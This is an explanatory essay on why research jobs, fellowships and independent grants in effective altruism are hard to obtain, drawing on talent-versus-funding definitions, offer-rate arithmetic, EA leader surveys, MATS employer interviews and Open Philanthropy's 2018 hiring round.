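# Why research jobs and independent grants in effective altruism are hard to obtain

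## Research jobs, research grants and two kinds of shortage

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and act on them. It is partly a research field and partly a community of donors, charity staff and people choosing careers. According to *What is effective altruism?*, an introductory essay on the movement's online forum, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries apply its ideas. They work on problems ranging from malaria and factory farming to pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Choosing between such different problems, and between ways of addressing them, takes research. Some people do that research for a living, and many others would like to.

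### What the research is

Charity evaluation is the easiest kind to picture. Staff at GiveWell, an American nonprofit that directs donors' money to health and development programmes, describe most of their work as desk research. They read academic studies (often randomised trials), build spreadsheets that estimate a programme's cost-effectiveness, and review monitoring data from the charities that run it. GiveWell's *How We're Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026) reports a team of 60 researchers in 11 subteams and a goal of granting at least $500 million in the year, or more than $8 million per researcher. In 2025, GiveWell spent tens of thousands of hours and conducted more than 200 formal investigations, which led to 131 grants (GiveWell, 2026).

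Animal welfare research often starts with counting. Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates, used United Nations data to estimate that the egg industry killed nearly eight billion male chicks across 176 countries in 2024, according to the *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026). In general cause research, researchers compare fields, asking for example whether the next million dollars would do more for hens, malaria patients or people not yet born. At Rethink Priorities, a think tank that works on several causes, philosophers and empirical researchers build models for such questions, including whether AI systems might matter morally.

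AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Much of the technical work resembles ordinary machine-learning research. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists research areas for its fellows that include keeping models honest once they outperform people, building models with deliberate faults to study how such faults arise, and working out what happens inside a model. AI policy draws on people with different skills. MATS, a large AI safety fellowship, looks for policy applicants who write well and know how governments work, particularly those with a background in national security, cybersecurity or US–China relations.

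### Ways of being paid to do it

The simplest arrangement is a staff post at a nonprofit. GiveWell has advertised a research analyst's job at $98,600 a year in most of the United States and $108,800 in New York or the San Francisco Bay Area. In July 2026, Rethink Priorities advertised a full-time remote post, *Researcher AI x Animals*, at $80,000 to $135,000. Posts like these usually have no end date, but they last only as long as the employer has money. Donors tie most of Rethink Priorities' funding to particular projects or causes. At the end of September 2025, it listed assets of $4.94 million against estimated spending of $5.75 million for the year, enough for about ten months. Staff researchers can't always choose their own questions, either. Rethink Priorities says its global health team spends only 5–10% of its time on independent research and most of the rest on commissions from clients.

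Safety teams inside AI companies also offer open-ended employment, and their budgets don't depend on philanthropy. The jobs depend instead on the company's plans and the researcher's standing there. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI denied it. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) relates that both sides agree senior staff within existing teams now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. Two months later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while one of the three said they had lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).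 Two disputed episodes at one company can't establish a rate of job loss, but they suggest that the risks differ from those at a nonprofit, where the usual worry is the next grant.

A fellowship is a fixed-term programme, usually paid, in which a newcomer does research under a mentor. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives typical terms: 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, $1,600 a week ($19,200 in total), housing, travel and weekday meals, and at least an hour a week with the mentor. Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can extend by six or twelve months, for a total of up to about fifteen months, and about 80% of those who applied to extend in recent cohorts were accepted. MATS tells fellows to treat the money as a private grant to an individual for tax purposes. Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months, with a possible extension, and pays $3,850 a week. It doesn't guarantee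 a job afterwards, but more than 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer.

University posts run longer. A doctorate takes roughly three to six years and a postdoctoral job commonly one to three. A tenured professorship, which is about as secure as paid research gets, comes only after these stages. EA money reaches universities partly through students. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, will pay for master's degrees, doctorates, postdocs and even a professor's year-long sabbatical under its *Career development and transition funding*.

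The same programme makes independent grants, which pay a person rather than an employer for some months of research or training. Its examples suggest that these grants usually last three to six months. A software engineer might get three months to earn security qualifications, a computational biologist four months to learn about screening orders for synthetic DNA, and a physicist with a new doctorate six months to learn machine learning. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* takes applications from individuals and organisations at any time and typically grants between $10,000 and $150,000.

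Independent grants are the least secure of these arrangements. Each grant ends on a set date, and nobody is obliged to give the recipient another. Waiting for a decision can also force applicants to give up on independent work. Coefficient Giving aims to review proposals within six weeks but doesn't promise it, and EA Funds concedes that applicants who can't get money in time may have to take a doctorate or a safer job instead. Grants to individuals can also be awkward for the charity that pays them. The Long-Term Future Fund, run by EA Funds, made small grants to individuals for years. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the 2026 announcement that ended it, lists grants to individuals among the legally complex grants that took up disproportionate time.

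Some people move from one of these arrangements to another. Bryce Cai, one of the grant recipients Coefficient Giving profiles, got funding to spend three to six months moving into AI safety. Those plans changed when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered Cai an internship, which became a full-time job. Cecil Abungu did two six-month stints at research institutes on a first grant, then received a second for a doctorate at Cambridge. Coefficient Giving chose these stories to advertise its programme, so they show that the route exists but not how often it works.

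### Talent-constrained and funding-constrained

Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints* describes two imaginary organisations that are a standard example in discussions of scarcity in EA. Each has ten staff and wants to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year and can afford more people, but it has been hiring for a year and has found nobody suitable. Organisation B has less than $1 million, which only just covers its current costs. Several suitable people have written to ask for work, but it can't afford to hire them.

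Organisation A is *talent-constrained*: it could do more if it found suitable people, and it has the money to pay them. Organisation B is *funding-constrained*: the suitable people are there and the money isn't. (The example keeps quiet about pay. Organisation A has half a million dollars a year for each of its present staff, so presumably it could offer more, and whether that would turn up anybody suitable is a separate question.)

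Most real organisations sit somewhere between A and B, and some are short of both money and people, or of neither. *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, a clarification by 80,000 Hours, the movement's main careers-advice organisation, describes a group that is short of both because it has a simple model that it could copy many times over, but only with a large number of expensive staff with a rare skill. Another group might be short of neither, because its managers can't supervise anyone else or because it doesn't yet know what to do next. *Constraints on effective altruism*, on the EA Forum, adds other possible constraints, including the capacity to vet people and projects. EA Funds argues that the shortage in AI safety is of organisations able to hire. It was raising money to start new ones when it wrote that, which is a reason for some caution, but a field can have willing donors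 and able applicants and still have too few employers.

Asking what one more person or one more dollar would add to a field is more useful than asking whether the field is short of talent or money. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) defines a cause as constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than extra funding equal to the worker's salary.

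Organisation A already has millions in the bank, so an extra $100,000 for a salary would go unspent, while another suitable researcher would produce a year of work. Organisation B already has a suitable researcher waiting, so it could use the $100,000 to hire them, while another applicant without funding would only lengthen the queue. An organisation short of both would gain something from either, and the relative value of the two can be expressed as a ratio, which can change from year to year.

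80,000 Hours has also defined an organisation as talent-constrained if someone who could take a reasonably important job there would contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give (taking a well-paid job elsewhere and donating). This definition is easier to misread, because an organisation can meet it without being short of candidates. If its best candidates are philosophers with modest earning power, they could donate only a little, so they might contribute more by working there even if the organisation had plenty of philosophers.

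The marginal definition is also easy to misread, and much of the confusion about EA jobs comes from misreading it. The "one more person" has to be a person *with that talent*. Under this definition, a suitable candidate is highly valuable, however many or few of the applicants are suitable. "AI safety is talent-constrained" therefore doesn't imply "AI safety would probably hire me." 80,000 Hours points out that hiring is harder when an employer needs a narrower profile, so a talent gap may be evidence that most people can't easily help.

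### How to read an offer rate

The easiest measure of applicants' success for employers to supply is the offer rate, which is the number of offers divided by the number of applications. 80,000 Hours estimates that a typical hiring process accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants. An employer three times as keen to hire as the average would accept 3–30%, and would still reject most applicants. We should therefore expect low offer rates almost everywhere, including in fields where employers badly want to hire.

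Acceptance rates are easy to mistake for a person's chance of finding work. If 300 people want the same 100 jobs and each sends 20 applications, there are 6,000 applications, or 60 for each job, and about 1.7% of them succeed. But if every job goes to a different person, 100 of the 300 people, or one in three, get a job.

The offer rate can move while nobody's prospects change, and prospects can change while the offer rate stays put:

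| People | Applications each | Jobs | Applications per job | Success per application | Share of people hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 100 | 15 | 6.7% | 33% |
| 300 | 20 | 100 | 60 | 1.7% | 33% |
| 300 | 40 | 100 | 120 | 0.8% | 33% |
| 6,000 | 1 | 100 | 60 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

An employer in the second case and an employer in the last would both report 60 applicants and one offer. Neither could tell which case it was in without knowing how many other jobs its applicants were trying for. And if everyone starts sending twice as many applications, perhaps because forms have become quicker to fill in, every employer's offer rate will halve. Employers may well say that competition has doubled, even though the same number of people get jobs.

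If a person's 20 applications are treated as independent draws, each with a 1 in 60 chance of success, the probability of at least one offer is 1 − (59/60)²⁰, or about 28.5%. This is below a third because some people get more than one offer. Once they decline the extra offers and those jobs go to someone else, the share of people who get a job rises to a third. The larger problem is that employers don't choose at random. If they all want the same qualities, the strongest hundred people could be nearly certain of a job and the other two hundred could have almost no chance, with the same averages. Any one person's odds may therefore be far from a third.

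Success rates for fellowships and grants need the same care. MATS lets people apply to any number of research tracks, and then to any number of mentors' streams within the tracks where they progress, but it makes each successful applicant only one offer. The success rate per stream application will therefore look much lower than the rate per applicant.

### The puzzle

Since 2015, people who advise and hire for EA organisations have said, on and off, that suitable people are scarcer than money. In its August 2026 call for applicants, MATS still described reducing AI risk as one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges. Over the same period, most applications for research jobs, fellowships and grants have failed.

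The definitions above show that there's no contradiction in this, but they don't establish which explanation is right. Most applicants may lack some specific skill. Or plenty may have it, but employers can't recognise it, or can't supervise or afford the people they would like to hire. The rejections may largely result from each person applying to many places, with most capable people finding a place in the end. Or the shortage may have been real in one field, in one year, and people kept repeating the phrase after the money had moved elsewhere. These explanations can overlap, and they imply different remedies. More training might help if applicants lack skills, but if the shortage is of salaries or supervisors, it mostly produces more rejected applicants. Telling the explanations apart requires knowing what employers meant by "suitable", how far the people they turned away fell short, whether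 there was money for another hire, and what happened to the rejected applicants afterwards.

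## What employers say they lack

Much of EA's discussion of a talent shortage stems from a 2015 article by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. Todd argued that the movement focused on money because its early members had asked how to spend money to do the most good. They had therefore looked for, and found, causes that needed money, while few people had looked for causes that needed staff.

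### Todd's case for talent gaps

Todd argued that money was no longer the main constraint on most causes that EA members already supported. In international development, anyone who founded another charity that met GiveWell's criteria would get its recommendation and tens of millions of dollars. In AI safety, university centres in Oxford (the Future of Humanity Institute) and Cambridge (the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) had just raised large grants and might not find enough good researchers to spend them on. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had added $1 million, which it thought would cover the remaining high-quality proposals. Todd doubted that higher salaries would help much, because the skills took years to learn and few people were interested in the work.

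Factory farming was the main exception. Jon Bockman of Animal Charity Evaluators told Todd that vegan advocacy charities had lots of enthusiastic volunteers and too little money to hire them. Todd also made an exception for anyone who thought cash transfers to the world's poorest people were the best thing to fund, because such transfers can absorb enormous sums.

Todd expected the imbalance to grow over the next two to five years. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold in a couple of years, because many of them had only just started their careers. Open Philanthropy was granting several tens of millions of dollars a year out of a possible $8 billion, and planned to reach hundreds of millions a year. Todd knew of nothing that would make the number of people able to do the work grow as quickly. In a footnote that he called especially uncertain, he suggested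 why the imbalance might last. Donors can't easily tell from day to day whether research is going well, so they prefer to fund people they trust who share their values, and more money achieves little once all of those people have jobs.

Todd concluded that fewer people should earn to give and more should build expertise. He suggested doctorates, think tanks, the civil service and start-ups in emerging markets, as well as jobs at EA organisations. He also conceded that only people with the right skill can fill a talent gap, unlike a funding gap, which anybody's money can fill.

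Much of his evidence came from conversations with people who led or funded organisations, and from a survey of 15 leaders by Tyler Alterman and Roxanne Heston. Such people are well placed to know what they would find useful. But a reader deciding whether to leave a career in finance also needed to know how many jobs there were, and hardly any of the evidence covered that.

### The leader surveys of 2017 and 2018

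Todd had proposed measuring the shortage by asking leaders how they would trade extra funding against potential hires. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports answers to questions of this kind from 38 people, most of whom responded at the EA Leaders Forum, an annual meeting of senior staff. A year later, 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) repeated most of the questions with 37 respondents. It lists four from Open Philanthropy, three from 80,000 Hours itself, one or two from each of 18 other organisations, and five others. The 18 organisations included GiveWell, DeepMind, OpenAI and several small research institutes.

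80,000 Hours wanted answers from at least one person at every organisation that had full-time staff and founders who identified strongly with EA. This rule left out the Against Malaria Foundation, Mercy for Animals and many other charities that EA donors support. The answers therefore mainly reflect research and community-building groups, many of them concerned with the long-term future.

Leaders picked the kinds of talent that their own organisation, and EA as a whole, would need more of. In 2018 they could pick up to six, and they were to think about the next five years. These are the numbers of leaders who chose some of the main categories:

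| Type of talent | Own organisation, 2017 | EA as a whole, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | EA as a whole, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist researchers | 20 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| Management | 15 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| Operations | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Government and policy experts | 6 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| Machine learning and AI expertise | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| Philosophers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In those years, about half the respondents wanted more generalist researchers for their own organisations. In 2018, 23 leaders thought EA needed more policy experts, but only seven wanted them for their own organisation. 80,000 Hours couldn't tell whether the other leaders wanted these experts to join governments, work for policy groups outside EA or found new ones. Someone who retrained in policy because of that answer would mostly have had to look for work with employers who hadn't taken part in the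 survey.

The most popular choice in 2017, with 41 mentions across the two columns, was good calibration, wide knowledge and an ability to work out what's important. 80,000 Hours admitted that this was "frustratingly vague" and close to asking for really smart people. In 2018, leaders reported that their hiring decisions depended most often on general mental ability, fit with the team and good judgement, and less often on specific skills. Applicants can't do much with this information, and can't easily tell from a rejection which quality they lacked.

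Leaders also rated how much talent and funding constrained their organisations, on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages in 2018 were 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding, both slightly higher than in 2017. In 2017, 18 leaders estimated how much more good they could do over three years with twice the funding or with twice the pool of applicants (adjusted for quality). On average, they expected to do 36% more good with the extra funding and 48% more with the extra applicants. Leaders put people ahead of money, but by much less than the slogan suggests.

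The similarity of the two years' results is a weak reason for more confidence in them, though 80,000 Hours took it as one. The organisations were largely the same, 80,000 Hours had emailed the previous year's participants to fill gaps, and it suspected that reading the earlier results had influenced some answers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which organises the forum, ran the next survey in 2019 and got answers from 33 of the 56 people it approached. CEA found little change in the constraint scores but noted that the respondents overlapped substantially with those of 2018, so the similar scores show that many of the same people hadn't changed their minds but don't confirm that they were right.

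### The price of losing a colleague

In the 2018 version of the question, leaders imagined that a typical recent hire had to stop working, for them or anyone else, for three years. They then said how much money they would have to receive to be indifferent to the loss.

| Hire | 10th percentile | Median | Average | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, 2017 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1.3 million | $1 million |
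| Junior, 2018 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $1.05 million | $3.21 million |
| Senior, 2017 | $500,000 | $1 million | $8.2 million | $19 million |
| Senior, 2018 | $380,000 | $3 million | $7.4 million | $20 million |

The junior hires included research assistants, events organisers and web developers. In 2018 the 90th-percentile answer was more than fifty times the 10th-percentile answer, for both junior and senior hires. 80,000 Hours called the answers very similar to those of 2017, though the senior median had tripled. With only 24 to 27 answers, spread so widely, a median can triple because a few different people took part. The averages are even less stable. In the original 2017 write-up, leaving out one answer reduced the average for a senior hire from $7.6 million to $3.6 million, which implies that one leader answered roughly $100 million.

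Some of the spread probably reflects real differences between organisations. 80,000 Hours' *Recap*, a set of notes from May 2019, points out that GiveWell had about 25 employees and moved about $100 million a year, or $4 million per employee. Someone who improved its recommendations by a few per cent could plausibly be worth millions of dollars over three years. Few other organisations in the survey had that much money to direct.

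Subtracting the cost of managing candidates also widens the relative differences between them. In an example from the same notes, a new employee uses $100,000 of a manager's time each year, so a candidate who produces $150,000 of value adds $50,000, and one who produces $110,000 adds $10,000. The first produces 36% more than the second but is worth five times as much to the employer.

Other reasons for high answers have little to do with the employee. An organisation that can raise money whenever it wants has little use for another donation, so its leader will ask for a huge sum before giving up a colleague. A high figure then shows that money was easy to get, but a donor or jobseeker could easily misread it as a measure of the colleague's worth. 80,000 Hours also thought that most people had answered after a couple of minutes, and that simple errors were quite likely. It is easy to picture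 losing a colleague, but it takes longer to think of everything one could do with a few million dollars, or of the work that managers could do with one fewer person to supervise.

The leaders were putting a price on a hypothetical trade, so we can't tell whether they would have accepted it at that price. Their pay policies are about the closest thing to a check, because an organisation that badly wants staff could raise salaries. Some leaders explained in 2017 why they didn't. One said that suitable people "just don't really exist", and others worried about fairness to existing staff. Another estimated that salaries 50% higher might increase hiring by about 10%, and would raise total costs by about 30% because everyone's pay would have to go up. At an organisation that spends $1 million a year and makes five hires, that is an extra $300,000 a year for half a hire, or $600,000 for each additional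 person. The median leader valued a junior employee at $250,000 that year, so on these numbers it made sense not to raise junior pay, even for a leader who had answered the survey sincerely.

Even then, one leader thought that plenty of people could eventually do the work, and that the difficulty was "coming to trust and train people".

### 80,000 Hours' corrections

Readers of the surveys soon asked why, if a junior employee was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, these organisations were hiring so slowly and turning away applicants who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours replied in October 2018 with an EA Forum post on the value of recent hires, arguing mainly that leaders had valued people they had already found, trained and come to trust. Doing the same with the next hire would take a lot of senior staff time, and the hire might not work out. A manager could reasonably think a current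 colleague irreplaceable and still choose to spend the spring writing reports or making grants instead of running a hiring round.

The surveyed groups were also limited in how fast they could grow. Most had fewer than 30 people, and young organisations are usually advised to hire slowly. If a group can absorb only two people in a year, it gains a lot from getting the best two, and it will reject the third and fourth however good they are. 80,000 Hours estimated that the surveyed organisations had together hired 30 to 50 people over the previous year. In May 2019 it estimated that there were roughly 20 to 40 openings a year across about 20 organisations, fewer than at one large consulting firm.

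Several commenters weren't satisfied. One, who had done recruitment outside EA, argued that each newly discovered burden of hiring made the survey figures less relevant to someone choosing between a job offer and earning to give, because a person who stays in finance and donates doesn't take up any manager's time. 80,000 Hours agreed that someone making this choice should use a lower figure, and roughly estimated that a month of senior staff time spent on hiring would reduce the value of a junior hire over three years by about 14%. The commenter still thought the figures were misleading. Another reader objected that people called organisations "talent constrained" when they couldn't use the talent available, though nobody would call an organisation "funding constrained" if it couldn't use more funding.

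The staff member who wrote the question admitted that its framing was "probably a mistake". By May 2019, 80,000 Hours was advising against relying on the precise figures when making career decisions.

Soon after the October 2018 reply, 80,000 Hours followed with a broader clarification, which took part of the blame for the confusion about talent gaps since 2015 and proposed to talk about specific skills instead. The groups it meant were much narrower than "talented people". In AI safety, they included machine-learning researchers who could do field-defining work and also understood the safety problem, and people with enough policy expertise and standing to take influential government posts. Another group was people who could run the operations of a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff.

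It added that the gaps had never been only at EA organisations, and that universities, governments and companies had many of the important jobs and could take on far more people. The 2015 article had indeed recommended think tanks and the civil service, but the surveys had drawn attention to EA organisations by asking a few dozen leaders, mainly from those organisations, what their latest recruits were worth.

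80,000 Hours also reported that gaps could close fast. Some positions that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier had recently attracted so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell the top ones apart. Similarly, mentions of operations staff fell more than those of any other category between the 2018 and 2019 surveys. When leaders added constraints in their own words in 2019, they most often named a lack of capacity to manage and onboard new people. One wrote that their organisation could hire more researchers if it could supervise them better.

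### Surveys since 2024

The forum, now called the Meta Coordination Forum, still surveys its attendees. In 2024 Rethink Priorities designed the questions with CEA and 80,000 Hours, and 25 attendees answered. A shorter version went to other organisations connected with EA, but only seven people replied, so their answers are only weak evidence of whether the attendees were unusual.

Attendees rated how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills over the next five years. Leadership and strategy rated highest, averaging 6.8 out of 7, and management, government and policy expertise, and media skills also rated well. Philosophical training came last at 3.0. Generalist research skills, which half the respondents had wanted in 2018, were now near the bottom. The comparison with 2018 is loose, because the 2024 question was about the whole movement and the organisers had chosen many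 attendees for their knowledge of EA's public image and funding. Still, the ratings give little reason to think a general "talent gap" will help someone get a research job.

Rethink Priorities also replaced the question about losing a colleague with two better ones. It asked employers how much they would need to be paid to take their second-choice candidate instead of their first, and how much to leave the job empty. The average answers were $88,737 and $272,222 for a junior post, and $455,278 and $1.45 million for a senior one. On average, then, employers thought a runner-up was much better than nobody. But the median value of a junior runner-up was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be about what a hire costs an organisation. An employer could therefore leave a junior post empty after its first choice says no, even though the runner-up could do the job.

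These questions are closer to the decision an employer faces, but the answers are still guesses. Attendees had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and two wrote afterwards that they felt rushed. Individual answers typically ranged over two or three orders of magnitude. One of the survey's designers suspected that if the high valuations are misleading, the cause is more likely to be social desirability than confusion, because it's awkward to put a low price on one's colleagues.

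The attendees put a much higher value on the whole community gaining somebody like their typical hire, at about $2 million for a junior person and $7.3 million for a senior one. Rethink Priorities observed that a project that brought in one such junior person a year would seem to deserve an annual budget of $2 million. This argument for spending on recruitment assumes that the new person will find somewhere to work, which could stop being true if enough were spent on recruitment without creating new posts.

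The closest thing to a successor is 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which covers only AI safety. Todd and a colleague heard from 38 people running organisations in the field. These employers found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Technical researchers aren't on the list. 80,000 Hours concluded that applicants often don't need ten years' experience or a niche skill, and that one to three years of policy experience can be enough. But it published the results as a newsletter for jobseekers, without counts, so we can't tell whether two employers or twenty were looking for Mandarin speakers.

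BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, heard from more than ten hiring managers that they mainly struggled to find people who could lead work independently from the start and who cared deeply about AI risk (*We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*). They would accept experience from outside the field but wanted a strong record. The description of BlueDot Impact's online event *AI Safety Needs Generalists* cites two recent analyses in which research vacancies each attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attracted only a few. If that is typical, an applicant for a research job in AI safety competes with many other qualified people, and the shortage employers describe is mostly in other jobs or at more senior levels.

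### What AI safety employers told MATS

The fullest recent account of those senior levels comes from MATS, the fellowship programme. In the last three months of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mainly about technical safety research. His interviews updated a round of 31 from early 2024, which yams, Jones and colleagues wrote up in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*.

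Teichman's interviewees described a field with many talented junior researchers and too few senior ones to supervise them. Even when there is money for more salaries, a senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the quality suffers. Employers are therefore extremely selective. They look for people who need little supervision, can set their own research direction and will contribute right away, which usually means people who are already experienced.

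An employer with no time to correct a mistake also wants good evidence about each applicant. Interviewees learned most from having worked with the person, or from a strong endorsement by a colleague whose standards they knew, and less from credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were little use, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Praise from a safety researcher they knew counted for much more, because they had some idea of how often that researcher gave it.

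This is sensible for each employer, but it changes what "suitable" means. A physicist in São Paulo and a recent MATS fellow might be equally good at research, but only the fellow has a mentor whom the employer knows. If the employer rejects the physicist, it may take this as further evidence that suitable people are rare. Some organisations found that even a three-month fellowship project was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

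Some of the larger, well-established organisations clearly had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount rules, rather than a lack of supervision, prevented it. At the leading AI companies, engineers who build safety methods into products mostly come from the existing workforce, because the work requires years of industry experience and nobody can study it from outside.

The interviews are less clear about which researchers employers want. MATS reports a strong preference for "iterators", who quickly run experiments on an established research agenda, but also a preference for people senior enough to set an agenda themselves. These preferences may partly come from different employers. But in reply to a reader, MATS described AI companies that want both in one person, or at least an iterator with "extreme research taste", meaning an unusually good sense of which ideas are worth pursuing.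 Either would be hard to find in any field. Interviewees also expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work.

MATS presents its report as a synthesis of impressions and gives no counts, so readers can't tell how many employers "some organisations" refers to. It chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. MATS also has an interest in what employers say they lack, because its fellowship supplies newcomers who have worked for months under a known mentor, which is the experience interviewees said they trusted. The report ends by inviting donations. Most of the other evidence also comes from organisations with an interest in the answer. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers, BlueDot trains them and CEA builds the community they come from, so all three have reason to believe that the field needs more people.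 Even so, MATS trains junior researchers and gains little by reporting its main finding, that employers can't absorb them. Leaders with no connection to its programme had also complained about supervision in 2019.

Respondents in all of these surveys and interviews were describing applicants they had mostly never seen at work, a problem that a larger sample of employers wouldn't fix. Employers find out how good their hires are, but they rarely learn that someone they rejected would have been excellent. A leader who believes that good researchers are rare could therefore be wrong for years without noticing. The surveys also didn't require respondents to report how many strong candidates they had rejected or what those people did next.

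A few researchers have begun to ask applicants as well. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to move into the field and seven with leaders of organisations and people who work on recruitment. Most of the 18 came forward after an earlier article by the same team, so they are also self-selected.

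## What hiring records show about the odds of a job

A few employers have published how many people applied, passed each stage and got an offer. These counts are firmer evidence than a leader's guess at what a colleague is worth, although each employer chooses which hiring rounds to publish.

Money wasn't the obstacle when Open Philanthropy searched for research analysts in 2018. Karnofsky writes in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that the organisation recommended well over $100 million in grants that year and chose to hold more in reserve until it was surer of its priorities. Hiring was also a major goal for the year. If any employer resembled the imaginary Organisation A, with millions in the bank and nobody suitable to hire, it should have been Open Philanthropy.

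### Open Philanthropy's 2018 round

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the round, described it the following March in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (2019). Staff screened résumés, then gave applicants three paid, remote work tests. The last two stages were an interview and a three-month trial in person. Trial participants got a salary, health insurance and help with moving, plus three months' severance if they didn't receive an offer. Fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew.

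Muehlhauser looks at the 58 people who did best on the work tests. Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to the trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of the 12, plus one applicant whose tests were so good that no trial was required. These five hires were about one in twelve of the top performers.

Neither of Open Philanthropy's accounts gives the total number of applicants, so the offer rate is unknown. One applicant who reached the second interview mentioned "many hundreds" of applicants in a comment on *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), a much-discussed post by a rejected jobseeker. The rate would be 1% with 500 applicants and 0.5% with 1,000. *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, a 2020 post on a personal blog, says only that it was below 5%.

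More than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share the organisation's aims. Fewer than one in twenty of them can have got a job. This rate is more useful than the rate for all applicants because it doesn't depend on how many hopeless applications arrived.

Muehlhauser concluded that the applicant pool was strong but that Open Philanthropy was not good at assessing or using it. Much of the work was new, and the organisation was still working out how analysts should evaluate its past grants and examine the assumptions behind its choice of causes. It therefore had no finished examples to show trialists, and few training materials. Nearly all trialists worked on one large project, an evaluation of Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme, without a clear idea of how staff would judge the result. They also found the trial more stressful than staff had expected.

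Staff also had trouble telling who would be good at the job. In most cases they didn't feel that they knew until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted that they could judge most late-stage candidates well in less than four to six weeks.

Open Philanthropy borrowed some of its take-home tests from GiveWell, which had refined them for years and knew what a good answer looked like, but these tests were less relevant to the job. A new test that simulated assessing a possible grant was closer to the job but may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas.

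The five people hired weren't necessarily the only applicants who were good enough. Muehlhauser suspected that several of the people he turned down could excel at Open Philanthropy later, and his team offered to put some of the strongest in touch with other employers. But a strong résumé didn't make someone ready for this job. Eight of the 12 trialists had passed every earlier stage and still weren't hired. We can't tell how many of the eight would have struggled anywhere, and how many would have done well with an employer that had a training manual and clearly defined work. Open Philanthropy asked a lot of junior analysts, since being "suitable" meant being able to contribute more or less immediately to work that nobody had yet defined.

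Rethink Priorities had a similar experience at about the same time. *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* reproduces comments by Peter Hurford, who was hiring for the organisation and was overwhelmed by good applicants. It expanded as fast as it responsibly could but still rejected many people it would have loved to hire. Hurford blamed a lack of money and management time, and the risk of growing too quickly. Open Philanthropy wasn't short of money, but it also had more strong applicants than it could absorb.

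### Networks and invitations

Open Philanthropy advertised widely in 2018, through a podcast, social media, university departments and cold approaches. Of the 58 top performers, 90% had heard of the advertisement through several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks, and none had come through a cold approach. At least ten of the 17 people invited to the trial, and at least two of the five hires, had also heard through several such sources.

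This doesn't prove that insiders do better, because Muehlhauser doesn't report how the other applicants had heard. If 90% of them also came through existing networks, insiders did no better than anyone else on the tests. The network could still matter, because people outside it may never have applied, and the new work test may have rewarded those who had already absorbed the network's ideas. Graders didn't know whose test they were marking, so favouritism is a less likely explanation at that stage.

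Roughly 40% of all applicants said they would need a visa to work in the United States, compared with 30% of the 58. Work visas were fairly hard for Open Philanthropy to get in 2018, so some of these people faced an obstacle unrelated to their tests.

Some good candidates may also have applied only because someone encouraged them. Muehlhauser thought that three of the five hires "plausibly" wouldn't have applied without encouragement. He used the word for any probability of 25% or more, so the expected number of hires lost without encouragement could be less than one. In its own hiring round that year, the Effective Altruism Foundation, a smaller group with offices in Berlin, had to persuade two of its four finalists to apply.

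### How well do the tests agree?

The foundation was hiring one research analyst and one operations analyst. It received 66 applications in two weeks and invited four people to a trial week. It then offered jobs to two of them, or 3% of applicants, and a longer trial to a third. Running the round took about 400 hours of staff time, or 200 hours for each job offer. Staff found that the typical applicant was a worse fit than they had expected, while the best applicants were a better fit.

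The foundation also published the correlations between scores on its tests, which employers rarely do. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relationship. Every applicant submitted a CV, answered 13 long questions on a form and took a 40-minute test of abstract reasoning. Those who passed this stage then took work tests.

| Scores compared | Correlation |
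|---|---|
| Form and reasoning test | 0.28 |
| Form and CV | 0.33 |
| Reasoning test and CV | 0.29 |
| Whole first stage and work test, research candidates (9 people) | −0.06 |
| Whole first stage and work test, operations candidates (7 people) | 0.57 |

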